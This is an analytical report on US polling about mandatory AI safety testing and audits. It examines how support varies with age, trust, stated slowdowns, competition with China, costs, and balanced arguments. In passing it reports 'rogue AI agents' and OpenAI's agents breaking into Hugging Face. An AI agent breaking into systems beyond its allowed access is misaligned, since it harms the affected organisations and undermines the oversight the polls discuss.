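The AI Policy Institute found its largest differences by age. Half of voters aged 18 to 34 preferred required review, compared with 74% of those 65 and older. Verasight found a smaller difference, with 84% of adults under 30 and 94% of those 65 and older supporting independent review.

The Annenberg survey doesn't show this pattern. In it, 74% of adults under 30 said the government had done too little, slightly more than the 70% of those 65 and older. The two surveys also differ on how age relates to general views of AI. In the AI Policy Institute's sample, 41% of the youngest voters and 73% of the oldest were more concerned than excited about AI. In Annenberg's, younger adults were more pessimistic, with 47% of those under 30 expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country over the next ten years, compared with 30% of those 65 and older. The surveys asked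 different questions, but the institute also used an opt-in panel, the type Pew found least accurate for young adults. The 24-point gap is too large to be sampling error, though the panel may have exaggerated it.

Similar shares of men (65%) and women (64%) preferred required review. But 26% of men preferred voluntary review, compared with 17% of women, and twice as many women as men were unsure. Among people who had a preference, 79% of women and 71% of men wanted the requirement.

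Frequent AI users may be slightly less supportive of regulation. Annenberg found that 63% of people who had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month said the government had done too little, compared with 71% of people who hadn't used it. This is weak evidence, because the 8-point difference is within its margin of error of about 9 points.

### Perceived risk and trust

People's beliefs about AI seem to matter more than who they are. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) analyzed answers from 1,099 US adults to the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey of May to July 2023 to try to predict support for slowing AI development and for banning some advanced AI. Both policies differ from required testing, so the results are only a guide to who might support it.

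In the researchers' analysis, demographics, politics and exposure to AI together explained 6% to 8% of the variation in support. Adding trust in government, AI companies and AI itself raised this to between 20% and 28%. Adding perceived risk, which combined four questions on whether AI would harm people or cause human extinction, raised it to 46%.

On the survey's seven-point scales, people who rated the risk 1.6 points higher (one standard deviation) were about 0.8 points (0.49 standard deviations) more supportive of slowing AI in the full model, and about one point more supportive of bans. People who trusted AI technology were less supportive of both policies, and those who trusted AI companies were less supportive of a slowdown.

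Among people with similar levels of trust in AI companies and AI, those who trusted government more were more supportive of both. Without that adjustment, the correlation between the trust index and support for slowing AI was close to zero (−0.05), because people who trust the government also tend to trust AI companies and AI, which lowers their support. Two of the three questions in the index were about whether governments have the power to regulate AI, which isn't quite trust. On the question directly about trusting governments, people with more trust were less supportive of slowing AI (a correlation of −0.28).

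These are associations in a single survey, so they don't establish that worry causes support for regulation. People who already dislike AI may report both. The newer Annenberg data also suggest that worry isn't necessary for that support. Among frequent AI users, only 29% expected AI to have a negative impact on the country, but 63% said the government had done too little to regulate it.

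## Does support fall when an audit is said to delay a release?

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have tested this by describing the same audit or red-teaming rule to two random groups, of either AI experts or the public, and telling only one group that the rule would delay a release. Pollsters have instead asked whether people want safety rules even if AI develops more slowly. Majorities of Americans say they do, ranging from 54% to 86% depending on the rule. But these polls don't show how many more people would have wanted the rules if the slowdown hadn't been mentioned, and none specified how long the slowdown would last.

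Experiments on mandatory audits have varied factors other than delay. For example, *Regulating AI-Based Remote Biometric Identification* (2024) measured public demand for bans and audits of systems that identify people from a distance, such as by their faces. The researchers varied whether the system was for use at a public event or for prosecuting criminals.

People who trusted AI more were less supportive of a ban, with support falling 0.18 standard deviations for each standard deviation of additional trust. Trust in AI had almost no relationship with demand for audits (0.04 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero). A plausible reason is that a ban takes the technology away, while an audit with no stated delay doesn't. If so, people who trust AI may start to object once an audit is long enough to feel like a temporary ban, and an experiment that tested only short delays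 would not detect this.

### Polls that name a slowdown

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, found the highest support. In it, 86% of US adults favored requiring AI developers to "meet independent safety standards, even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed this. Among those who took a side, 91% were in favor.

The question is about standards, not audits. "Independent" could mean that outsiders write the standards, that outsiders check whether companies meet them, or both. The wording also leaves open whether any check would come before release. The timing probably raised support, since the poll followed widely reported warnings about rogue AI agents, and 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Respondents may also not have been troubled much by a burden that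 seems to fall on AI companies, since 74% had little or no trust in those companies' leaders.

Quinnipiac mentioned a downside only to supporting the standards, whereas Gallup mentioned a downside to each option. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports on a 2025 survey that Gallup ran with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with American technological competitiveness. In it, 80% of adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. Another 9% wanted AI developed as quickly as possible even if that meant reducing the rules, and 11% were unsure. Support for keeping the rules was 88% among Democrats and 79% among both Republicans and independents.

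"Maintain" is an odd word for a country with few such rules, and it may have attracted people who prefer to leave things as they are. Gallup also did not ask which rules people had in mind. In the same survey, 97% agreed that AI safety and security should be subject to rules and regulations. The 17-point gap between that figure and the 80% may not be due only to mentioning a drawback, because the 97% can include people who would let companies write the rules themselves.

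Of the people who preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible, 56% trusted it at least somewhat to make fair and unbiased decisions, compared with 30% of those who preferred to keep the rules. But so few people preferred speed that most of those who trusted AI still wanted to keep the rules, even if that slowed development. About 80% of all adults preferred to keep the rules and about 31% trusted AI, so of those who trusted AI, roughly 0.80 × 0.30 / 0.31, or 77%, wanted to keep the rules and about 16% preferred speed.

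Demand Progress found the lowest support in its September 2025 survey, although the group campaigns for stricter regulation. 54% of adults thought more government oversight was more important, even if it meant slower AI progress. 23% chose faster progress, even if it meant less oversight, and 23% were unsure.

In the same year, Demand Progress and Gallup asked people to choose between safety and speed in nearly the same format. Among respondents who took a side, 70% accepted a slowdown in the Demand Progress poll and 90% did in Gallup's. Both questions mentioned the slowdown, so it can't explain the gap. The difference between the policies probably explains much of it. Gallup offered the option of keeping what it called safety rules, while Demand Progress offered more government oversight, in a sentence that didn't mention safety.

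### Many people want AI to slow down anyway

In its poll, Quinnipiac also asked adults what AI companies in the US should do about the pace of development, and gave them four options. Of those polled, 30% said companies should stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% said they should slow down. The other 23% picked one of the remaining options or gave no answer. So the clause "even if it slows down AI development" described something that 77% of adults already wanted.

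The answers to the two questions together limit how many people could have accepted a slowdown they didn't want. If the same adults answered both, at least 63% (86 + 77 − 100) supported the standards and also wanted companies to slow down or stop. Between 9% (86 − 77) and 23% (86 − 63) supported the standards without wanting a slowdown. Support among the 23% of adults who chose neither slowing nor stopping could therefore be anywhere from 39% (9/23) to 100%. It is probably well below the overall 86%, since people happy with the current pace have the most reason to oppose a rule that slows it.

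Some of the other 77% may still see a drawback. The option to stop included a safety evaluation, so some people who chose it may regret the lost time but accept it for the sake of safety. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) describes a poll with the same problem. In that poll, 77% wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs, and 23% wanted quick development, even if that meant mistakes. Support for going slowly ranged from 63% of millennials to 91% of baby boomers. It's hard to know how many of these supporters cared about the pace and how many just didn't want mistakes.

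People seem to care how severe a slowdown is. In a June 2026 poll, the AI Policy Institute asked likely voters about a temporary ban on building more powerful AI, which would last until research proved such systems safe. When the alternative was no regulation, 63% preferred the ban and 17% preferred no regulation. When the alternative was a set of mandatory safety measures, only 21% chose the ban and 66% chose the measures. Most voters would apparently accept an open-ended halt over no rules, but would rather have some protection without a halt. They might similarly turn down a year-long audit if they were offered a shorter one.

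Some people may also want a pause without a particular use for it in mind. Just Capital (2026), a nonprofit that polls Americans about business, asked supporters of a pause in AI development what they most wanted companies to address during it. The concerns they named most often were data privacy and security (21%) and AI safety, including the risk of losing control (20%), but 23% named no specific concern.

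### Why subtracting one poll from another doesn't work

The AI Policy Institute's June poll has the most questions that combine a slowdown with testing or review before release, though not all of its eight oversight framings mention a slowdown. The table below shows the framings most relevant to testing, along with a cybersecurity question and the polls already described.

| Poll | Policy | Cost or objection named | For | Against, or for the alternative | Share of those taking a side |
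|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Independent safety standards | Slower development | 86% | 9% | 91% |
| Vigers and Lall (Gallup) | Keeping safety and data security rules | Slower development | 80% | 9% | 90% |
| AI Policy Institute | Bill requiring companies to test before release | Slower innovation, government control | 71% | 13% | 85% |
| AI Policy Institute | Cybersecurity requirements for AI developers | Compliance costs, slower development | 70% | 14% | 83% |
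| AI Policy Institute | Formal review instead of light-touch oversight | Red tape, slower innovation | 68% | 20% | 77% |
| AI Policy Institute | Formal review before release | Red tape, slower innovation, government control | 65% | 19% | 77% |
| AI Policy Institute | Required instead of voluntary review | None | 65% | 22% | 75% |
| AI Policy Institute | Government testing for national security | Slower development, government influence | 59% | 23% | 72% |
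| Demand Progress | More oversight instead of faster progress | Slower progress | 54% | 23% | 70% |

Quinnipiac's 91% is 6 to 19 points above the 85%, 77% and 72% for the institute's three support-or-oppose questions on testing and review. All four questions mention a slowdown, so these gaps can't measure the effect of mentioning one.

The polls also differ in ways that leaving out undecided respondents can't correct for. The institute's three questions included the objection that the government would gain too much control or influence, which Quinnipiac's did not. They attributed the claim of a slowdown to opponents or critics, while Quinnipiac used "even if" to present the slowdown as a possible result of the policy. The institute polled likely voters in June, a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Quinnipiac released its poll of all adults at the end of September.

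The policies in the institute's poll also differ. The bill with 71% support would have companies conduct the tests themselves. The question with 59% support, the lowest for any of the institute's questions in the table, is about testing by government experts, which the government was already doing under an arrangement that companies have so far joined voluntarily.

The results by party suggest that who did the testing mattered more than the slowdown. Across the four questions on testing or review that mentioned a slowdown, Republican support stayed between 64% and 72%, while Democratic support ranged from 56% to 76%. Democrats were least supportive of the existing national-security tests (56%), more supportive of a review that White House officials were considering (64%), and most supportive of a review like the one for new drugs (76%), which the question attributed only to "other officials".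 A slowdown mentioned in all four questions doesn't easily explain these differences. More likely, many Democrats didn't want this administration to do the testing. In the sample, 94% of Democrats disapproved of President Trump.

Question order may also have affected the answers. If the questionnaire ran in its published order, people answered the question on national-security testing before any other question about AI, and the question on the safety-testing bill near the end. By then they had been asked whether losing control of AI was a serious risk and whether the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch. Those questions may have made testing seem more urgent.

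### The closest comparisons with and without a slowdown

Four rough comparisons with questions that leave out the slowdown are possible, and each changes something else at the same time.

| Without a slowdown | With a slowdown | Change in share of those taking a side | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight: independent review before deployment (89%) | Quinnipiac University Poll: independent safety standards (91%) | +2 points | Policy, pollster, date |
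| Verasight: independent review before deployment (89%) | AI Policy Institute: companies must test before release (85%) | −4 points | Policy, pollster, added objection about government control |
| AI Policy Institute: required instead of voluntary review (75%) | AI Policy Institute: formal review instead of light-touch oversight (77%) | +2 points | Alternative offered, added comparison with drug review |
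| Demand Progress: proof of safety before release (86%) | Demand Progress: more oversight instead of faster progress (70%) | −16 points | Policy, question format |

These comparisons conflict on whether a slowdown lowers support. The two that use a single poll are better because they at least hold the sample and date constant, but their results are very different.

In the AI Policy Institute's poll, both questions asked people to choose between government review before release and leaving testing to the companies. Support for review didn't fall when the second question mentioned red tape and slower innovation. It was 65% in the first question and 68% in the second. However, the second question also described the alternative less favorably, saying the government would step in mainly after problems occur, which could have hidden a drop of several points.

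In Demand Progress's survey, 76% supported requiring proof of safety, but only 54% supported more oversight even if it slows progress. At least 22% of adults therefore wanted the proof but did not choose the oversight. Half of this fall is accounted for by a rise in the share who were unsure, from 12% to 23%. A person can also consistently want companies to prove that their products are safe without wanting more government oversight in general. The 16-point drop in the table therefore probably overestimates how much the prospect of slower progress reduced support.

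Fathom's *AI Governance* comes closest to asking the same question with and without a trade-off. Fathom, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, surveyed 2,036 people online between January 29 and February 4, 2026, according to Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026). Respondents first rated how important 20 principles were for a good future with AI. They then rated principles that included a trade-off, such as verification "even if it slows innovation". With the trade-off included, 86% still rated trust and verification as important, and Fathom concluded that support had "barely moved".

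This is the best evidence that mentioning a vague slowdown reduces support only a little, but it isn't strong. Everyone first rated the principles with no slowdown mentioned, which may have led them to keep their later answers consistent. The 86% combines different degrees of importance, so it would not show people moving from "very important" to a milder degree. Rating a principle as important is also a weaker commitment than supporting a law.

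The survey's third stage suggests that support for checks before release is less solid. In the first stage, 90% said it was important to verify that AI products for children are safe before anyone uses them. But Fathom found the public split when the choice was between verification before launch and faster deployment with ongoing monitoring, even though child safety had been the public's top priority.

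Fathom's two summaries seem to contradict each other. In one, Americans put trust and accountability ahead of speed and innovation, while in the other they want safeguards but "not at the cost of speed, control, or American leadership". The question format can explain much of this. An "even if" question asks people to choose between a safeguard with a drawback and no safeguard. Fathom's third stage also let them choose some safety by releasing the product now and watching it closely. Opponents of a mandatory audit would probably propose something similar, so the split may be a better guide to a real debate than the 86%.

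The AI Policy Institute could easily have tested whether support falls by asking everyone its question on the testing bill but mentioning slower innovation to only a random half. Allowing for the precision lost to weighting, it could have estimated the effect to within about 8 points. That would have been enough to rule out either a large drop or no drop, but not to detect a drop of 3 or 4 points.

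### Slower development, a later product and a delay of known length

Even a well-designed test of "slower development" would only partly answer the question, because an audit can delay a release without slowing development. Suppose an audit delays the release of Heron, the imaginary model from the first section, from June until September. Customers wait three months, but the company can use Heron internally and start training its successor in the meantime, so its research may continue at full speed. An audit can also slow development without delaying the release, if it finishes by June but takes up a lot of the time researchers would have spent on their next project.

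Nearly all the polls above are about slower development, an abstract burden that seems to fall mostly on companies. Pollsters have barely tested support for delaying a product that people want, which would affect the respondents themselves. Fathom's question about children's products comes closest, since verification meant launching later. The poll in which 77% wanted AI developed slowly mentioned delayed breakthroughs, but it named no product or rule.

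Heavy users have the most to lose from a later release. Fathom found that the people who use AI most were consistently the most willing to trade governance for speed, and that they were somewhat more likely to be young, male and Republican. Support might therefore fall most in this group when a survey question mentions a delayed product. But most users would still have the current version during an audit, so the wait may bother them less than the phrase "delayed release" suggests. It could bother people more if they are waiting for an AI system that does something entirely new, such as a medical tool.

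No poll among those described here has tested a delay of stated length. This matters because people have to imagine a length when the question doesn't give one. Suppose that 95% of people would accept an audit that delays a release by a month, 76% would accept six months and 45% would accept a year. Suppose also that when a question just mentions a delay, 70% of people imagine a month, 20% imagine six months and 10% imagine a year, regardless of what they would accept. The question would then record this much support:

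0.70 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.76 + 0.10 × 0.45 ≈ 0.86

Quinnipiac's figure of 86% could come from a public in which most people would reject a one-year delay, or from one in which 86% would accept a delay of any length. The poll doesn't show which is true, and a legislator choosing between a quick audit and a thorough one would need to know. If people tend to imagine short delays, the existing polls are a fair guide to support for the lightest audits, which can take only a few weeks, and probably overstate support for deeper ones.

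## Do people still want safety rules if rivals gain or benefits are lost?

Most Americans still choose safety when pollsters ask them to choose between it and staying ahead of China or promoting innovation. In national polls, 60% to 81% of those who take a side choose safety, although President Trump's most committed voters split evenly when choosing safety would mean China advances faster. Nearly all of these questions concern safety rules or the pace of AI in general, so they are only an indirect guide to opinion on audits. Pollsters have rarely asked about losses people would notice in their own lives, such as higher prices or delayed medical treatments.

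### A smaller lead over China

David Sacks, who used to be the White House's AI czar, has argued that regulation could make the United States lose its lead in AI, as have Senator Ted Cruz and President Trump. The polling firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters about this tradeoff from April 3 to 7, 2026. Swartz (2026) reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that a majority preferred stricter rules even if that might mean ceding the lead to China. Republicans were more opposed than Democrats or independents, but more Republicans supported the rules than opposed them. Swartz gives no percentages for these results, so the size of the majority is unclear.

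The firm published more detail about a similar poll of 2,299 registered voters in March 2025 (Change Research, 2025). Respondents could choose strict rules on AI safety and fairness, even if these slowed innovation and made American companies "less competitive globally". Or they could choose fewer rules, so that the US could innovate quickly and compete, even if this increased the risks. Voters preferred strict rules by 62% to 20%, with majorities in both parties and among independents. Because the strict option combined two drawbacks, the result can't show which of them put people off.

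The previous question in the survey was about US policies to slow China's AI development. Change Research's *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation* (2025) reports that 65% of the same voters considered preserving the American lead a worthwhile goal, including 53% of Democrats, 61% of independents and 80% of Republicans. At least 27% of voters (62 + 65 − 100) must therefore have both endorsed that goal and chosen strict rules despite some loss of competitiveness.

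Some people may accept losing the U.S. lead in AI because they don't believe it exists. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found in June that 36% of adults thought China was more advanced in AI, while 12% thought the United States was. 18% considered them about equal, and 33% weren't sure. Someone who thinks China is already ahead gives up nothing by agreeing to "potentially cede" the lead, but might still mind falling further behind.

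Other pollsters have mentioned China only as a reason to go fast. In a Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters, reported by Balara (2025) in *Fox News Poll*, 8 in 10 favored developing AI carefully to manage the risks, and 2 in 10 favored moving rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. The sample was a good one, drawn at random from a national voter file in December 2025. But the careful option, as Balara describes it, doesn't say that China would overtake the United States, so a voter could choose it and still expect the United States to keep its lead.

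The wording of an older poll made caution even easier to choose. TIME reported that the AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,040 Americans in late June 2024, and that 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred a "careful controlled approach" to racing to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. The careful approach meant preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States, so a voter worried about China had a reason to pick either option. In the same poll, 50% wanted the United States to use its lead to keep any country from developing powerful AI, through safety limits and "aggressive testing requirements", while 23% wanted to build such AI as fast as possible to outpace China.

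The AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll includes the only question of this kind about review before release. Likely voters were told that some leaders wanted the government to help American companies innovate quickly and stay ahead of foreign competitors, while some officials worried about releasing the most advanced models without review. They preferred more active safety review by 69% to 19%. Support was no lower than on a neighboring question that mentioned no cost (65% to 22%) or one that mentioned red tape and slower innovation (68% to 20%), so a passing reference to foreign competitors doesn't seem to reduce support much. However, the safety option listed cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks among the risks the review would check for, which probably raised support for it.

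### When the China argument does more damage

Support for safety rules is weaker in polls that ask people to consider China or accept that it will gain. The clearest case is an undated survey by America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, which asked the same people twice. At first, 66% preferred policies that limit rapid AI development in the United States and 19% preferred policies that allow it. After they considered the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, 50% still preferred limits and 33% preferred developing AI as quickly as possible. Among those with a preference, support for limits fell from 78% to 60%.

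This is probably close to the largest effect a China argument can have in a survey. The group also asked whether the Chinese Communist Party leading in AI was a greater risk to American safety than rapid development at home (43% agreed) and whether people trusted the party to comply with an international agreement (74% did not). If those questions came between the first and second asking, respondents had in effect heard one side's case before answering again. They may also have taken the repeated question as a hint to reconsider. Naming the Communist Party rather than China may matter too. The survey probably dates from soon after the 2022 White House document it discusses, which would put it before the AI incidents of 2026.

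Even so, limits won. The group's own advice on using the data concedes that rapid development "is still a minority position".

The China argument also persuades some voters more than others. In May 2026, POLITICO's *Poll* (2026) reported on a question that made the trade-off explicit. Among Trump voters who don't identify with his MAGA movement, 54% put safe and well-regulated AI first, even if that meant China developed faster. MAGA voters split 42% to 42% between that and developing AI as quickly as possible to beat China, even with fewer safeguards. They are the only group in any of these polls that doesn't clearly favor safety. But they don't reject regulation altogether, since only 13% of all Trump voters wanted the federal government to stay out of regulating AI.

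Support is also lower for standards that other countries would share. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, 55% supported and 26% opposed working with other countries on safety standards for advanced AI, the lowest support for any of the eight proposals presented with an argument on each side. Opponents' arguments included slower progress "while adversaries like China continue developing AI without restrictions" and foreign influence over American companies. Republicans were the most doubtful, with 49% in support and 33% opposed. Either argument could explain their greater doubt, but only the one about slower progress would apply to a domestic audit.

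China can also be a reason to regulate. When the same voters had to choose a priority for AI policy, 71% chose keeping powerful AI away from America's enemies and maintaining America's strategic advantage, and 17% chose giving developers the freedom to innovate. Supporters of a testing bill in that poll argued that tests would stop adversaries from exploiting unsafe American technology. An audit that checks whether a company can protect its model from theft might therefore appeal to the people who worry most about China. No pollster here has tested whether describing an audit that way changes support compared with a plain description.

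### Why rating goals gives a different picture from choosing

When a poll asks about each goal separately, people can say that all of them are important. From September 24 to 28, 2026, the AP-NORC Center asked 2,140 adults from a probability-based panel to rate several possible goals for the government's approach to AI. About 8 in 10 said keeping AI under human control was extremely or very important, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Nearly as many said this about protecting workers. About half said it about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China.

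Respondents did not have to give anything up when they made these ratings. A person could call both human control and competition with China "very important" because they want both equally or see no conflict between them. The ratings are therefore almost no guide to which goal people would choose if they had to pick one. Suppose 80% rate human control as highly important and 48% say the same about competing with China. Between 28% and 48% of people must then rate both highly. If it is 48%, another 32% rate only control highly and 20% rate neither highly. In a forced choice, the share choosing control could then be anywhere from 32%, if everyone else preferred to compete with China, to 100%.

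The forced choices above show that most people who value both safety and speed put safety first, or at least that many do. But forced choices also distort answers, because they present the two goals as conflicting. Someone who thinks a three-week audit wouldn't affect the race with China must still choose between them.

Apparent support also depends on which answers on a rating scale are counted. In June, Pew Research Center asked how important it was for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI. 43% said extremely or very important, and another 34% said somewhat important. An advocate of speed could combine these and report that 77% think American leadership matters, but that figure is not directly comparable to AP-NORC's 8 in 10 for human control because the two count different levels of conviction. Quinnipiac's finding that 69% consider staying ahead of China important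 is hard to compare with either.

Ratings are more useful for identifying who might be swayed by a drawback of safety rules. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans wanted the government to prioritize human control and innovation, but the parties differed more on competition with other countries. In Pew's survey, 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats rated leadership as extremely or very important. These results suggest that mentioning China should widen the gap between the parties more than mentioning innovation. It didn't in the AI Policy Institute's poll, where Democrats were 12 points more supportive of review than Republicans in both versions, but that poll mentioned foreign competitors only in passing.

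Age differences are larger, and they seem to depend on which trade-off the question mentions. Pew found that 26% of adults under 30 and 56% of those 65 and older gave American leadership high importance. In the December Fox News poll, which mentioned China, voters under 30 were more likely than those 65 and older to want careful development. The pattern reversed in a May 2026 Fox News poll that mentioned innovation instead, where 66% of voters under 30 put protecting the public first, compared with 88% of those 65 and older. Competition with China may therefore be a stronger argument against safety rules among older voters, and innovation a stronger one among younger voters. The two Fox News questions differed in other ways, and each poll included relatively few young voters, but the 22-point gap in May is unlikely to be due to chance.

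### Less innovation, slower growth and later cures

In the May poll of 1,002 registered voters, 80% said AI regulation should prioritize protecting the public interest and 19% said promoting innovation (Fox News, 2026). Democrats (83%) and Republicans (77%) were similarly likely to choose the public interest. This is weaker evidence that voters accept slower innovation than the 80% suggests, because they were only ranking two aims. Someone who thinks regulation can do both well would still have to put one first, and "the public interest" is hard to reject.

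The majority was smaller when people chose between levels of regulation. In August 2026, 59% of Americans wanted AI strictly regulated because of its potential risks, while 25% wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation, according to Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026). Among those who chose a side, 70% wanted strict regulation. Both options were strongly worded, so people who wanted something in between may have chosen neither.

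People may care more about losing the benefits of innovation than about losing innovation in the abstract, but the polls provide much less evidence about those benefits. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published in September, found that Americans were optimistic about scientific advances from AI but wanted to slow its development without stopping it. These are separate findings, though, and they don't show how many people would wait longer for a particular advance.

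Pollsters have tested support for safety rules mainly against innovation and competition with China, the two goals that people rated lowest in the AP-NORC poll. They have paid less attention to economic growth, which most adults in that poll rated as highly important. Only about half said the same about innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. A question that said an audit requirement would slow economic growth might therefore cut support more than one about innovation. But it might not persuade people who expect AI to take jobs, since slower adoption could benefit them. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver interviewed about the poll, said his main concern about AI was job losses, including the loss of his own job.

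Lower prices may be the benefit most likely to change minds. The Cicero Institute's *2025 National AI Poll* (2025) asked 1,170 likely voters in February 2025 whether it should be easier or harder for companies to develop AI that aims to reduce the cost of groceries, utilities and gasoline. 45% said easier, 9% said harder, 25% wanted no change and 21% had no opinion. Republicans and Democrats both preferred easier development, at 52% and 43%.

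This result is compatible with support for safety rules. The institute's question mentioned a benefit but no risk, whereas some polls about testing mention no downside. People could also want fewer obstacles for a grocery-pricing tool and strict checks on frontier models. But the result shows that the public isn't reluctant about every form of AI, and that a concrete household benefit appeals to people. They may doubt that the benefit would materialize, though. Only 14% of respondents in an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey expected AI to have a positive effect on household utility costs.

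### Which costs matter most

The table puts the choices in order of support for the safety option.

| Poll | Safety option | What the question set against it | For safety | For the alternative, or opposed | Share of those taking a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, May 2026 | Regulation that puts the public interest first | Promoting innovation | 80% | 19% | 81% |
| Balara (Fox News), December 2025 | Careful development | Staying ahead of countries like China | About 80% | About 20% | About 80% |
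| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | More active review before release | Quick innovation, staying ahead of foreign competitors | 69% | 19% | 78% |
| Change Research, March 2025 | Strict rules | Innovation and global competitiveness | 62% | 20% | 76% |
| Rutgers University, August 2026 | Strict regulation | Promoting innovation | 59% | 25% | 70% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Safety standards shared with other countries | Slower progress while China is unrestricted, foreign influence | 55% | 26% | 68% |
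| America's New Majority Project, undated | Limits on AI development | China becoming the world leader | 50% | 33% | 60% |
| POLITICO, May 2026 (MAGA Trump voters) | Safe, well-regulated AI | Beating China | 42% | 42% | 50% |

Questions that mention China are spread over most of the table, so China has no fixed effect on support. The three lowest results come from questions about China possibly gaining, while the questions near the top presented foreign competition as a reason for speed. One of those three covers only MAGA voters and another concerns international standards, so the order is suggestive at best. Together with the before-and-after drop, it suggests that a Chinese gain reduces support more than any other downside pollsters have tested. Innovation seems to matter less, but nobody has tested it with the same kind of before-and-after questions.

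Support for an audit might fall much less, because "strict rules" is vague enough to include permanently slowing American companies, while an audit need not slow a developer's research. But support could fall more if people imagined a Chinese competitor releasing its model during the audit. A useful survey question would state how long the audit would take and what China was expected to do in the meantime.

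These polls don't measure whether people would accept an audit that made AI products more expensive or delayed a medical use of AI. The AI Policy Institute's cybersecurity question comes closest because it includes compliance costs, but voters had no reason to think they would pay those costs themselves.

These pollsters also haven't asked about smaller competitors. Brundage and colleagues estimate that even the lightest audit would cost several hundred thousand dollars, which is trivial for OpenAI but could be a serious expense for a start-up. Requiring audits of every developer could therefore protect the largest companies from competition, and many people who want audits distrust those companies. A law that applied only to large frontier developers, as Illinois's does, would mostly avoid this problem, so a fair poll question would have to say which companies must pay for an audit.

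## How firm is the support once people hear both sides?

About 8 in 10 Americans still favor required tests for some AI systems after reading a briefing and strong arguments on each side. But in 2024, only 28% of likely California voters supported an AI safety bill when a pollster gave them just the opponents' case. Support therefore seems to hold up much better when people hear both sides than when they hear only from opponents. Even firm support may put little pressure on politicians, because most people care more about other issues when they vote.

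### What respondents read in the Maryland surveys

The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation surveyed 3,610 registered voters in February 2024 and 1,202 adults from July 30 to August 7, 2025, using nearly identical wording both times. In the newer questionnaire, *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), respondents first read about what AI can do and how it might help people, for example by detecting tumors earlier, and then about its harms, such as biased decisions and stolen data. They also read that the government can either act after a product has hurt someone or try to prevent the harm, as it does by requiring tests of new drugs.

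The proposal covered AI programs that make important decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, a job or insurance coverage for a medical treatment. The government, or an independent body it had verified, would test whether a program followed regulations, protected data and treated groups fairly. A program that failed could not go into general use. This was closer to government approval than to an audit, and it wasn't aimed at frontier models. A general chatbot would need the test only if someone planned to use it for important decisions about people.

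Respondents next rated five arguments for the proposal and five against, in alternating order. Experts on each side of the debate had reviewed the whole text to check that the briefing was balanced and the arguments were the strongest available. According to the program's 2024 report, the researchers revised the text in response and used a readability formula to check that someone with a high school education could follow it.

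The table shows the share of respondents who found each argument very or somewhat convincing. The 2024 figures come from the Program for Public Consultation's *Survey on Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

| Argument | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| For: the government should prevent mass harm, as it does with drugs | 86% | 83% |
| For: companies cut corners on testing, so caution is worth some lost innovation | 84% | 84% |
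| For: untested AI has wrongly accused thousands of people of fraud | 87% | 84% |
| For: companies use AI to exploit customers | 87% | 82% |
| For: AI can treat some groups worse than others | 81% | 77% |
| Against: caution would hurt innovation and raise prices | 51% | 60% |
| Against: industry can develop tests faster than the government | 59% | 64% |
| Against: existing laws already make companies liable | 56% | 62% |
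| Against: companies have their own reasons to fix problems | 49% | 59% |
| Against: federal bureaucrats would build their own bias into the tests | 66% | 69% |

In the final vote in 2025, 79% favored the proposal and 20% opposed it, compared with 81% and 19% in 2024.

### What the vote shows about costs

Many people accepted that the test would have drawbacks and still wanted it. In 2025, 60% of adults found the argument about innovation and prices convincing, and 79% favored the proposal. At least 39% (60 + 79 − 100) must therefore have done both, which is at least 65% of those who found the argument convincing.

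"Convincing" is a weak test, though, since at least 53% of adults found both the argument about cutting corners and the argument about biased bureaucrats convincing. Some of that overlap probably comes from a tendency to agree with any statement. The two sides differ more clearly in the share of adults who called an argument "very convincing", which was 33% to 47% for each argument in favor and 19% to 25% for each argument against.

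The 79% also includes some reluctant supporters. Before voting, respondents rated how acceptable the proposal was from 0 to 10, with 5 labeled "just tolerable". In 2025, 70% gave it a 6 or higher, 15% gave it a 5 and 15% gave it less. The final question offered no "not sure" option, so people in the middle had to vote for or against. At least 9% of adults voted for a proposal they had rated 5 or lower.

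Neither survey measured how much the arguments changed people's minds. The researchers didn't ask respondents what they thought of testing before presenting the arguments, and they had no comparison group that voted without reading them. Demand Progress's survey a month later allows a rough comparison. In that survey, 86% of adults who took a side wanted companies to prove their systems safe before release. The Maryland figure, also among those who took a side, is about 80%. Hearing the other side might therefore reduce support by a few points, but the two policies differ enough that the true effect could be larger or zero.

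The briefing may also have increased support for the proposal. It compared AI tests to drug tests before any argument appeared, and the first argument was always in favor. It also left out how long a test would take.

Support was slightly lower for letting the government look more closely at how companies build AI. In 2025, 74% favored making companies disclose, on request, a summary of their training data and how they obtained it. This was 5 points below support for the test itself, although 78% were convinced by an argument that testing a program's outputs would miss some problems. The deepest audits need far more access than this proposal would give.

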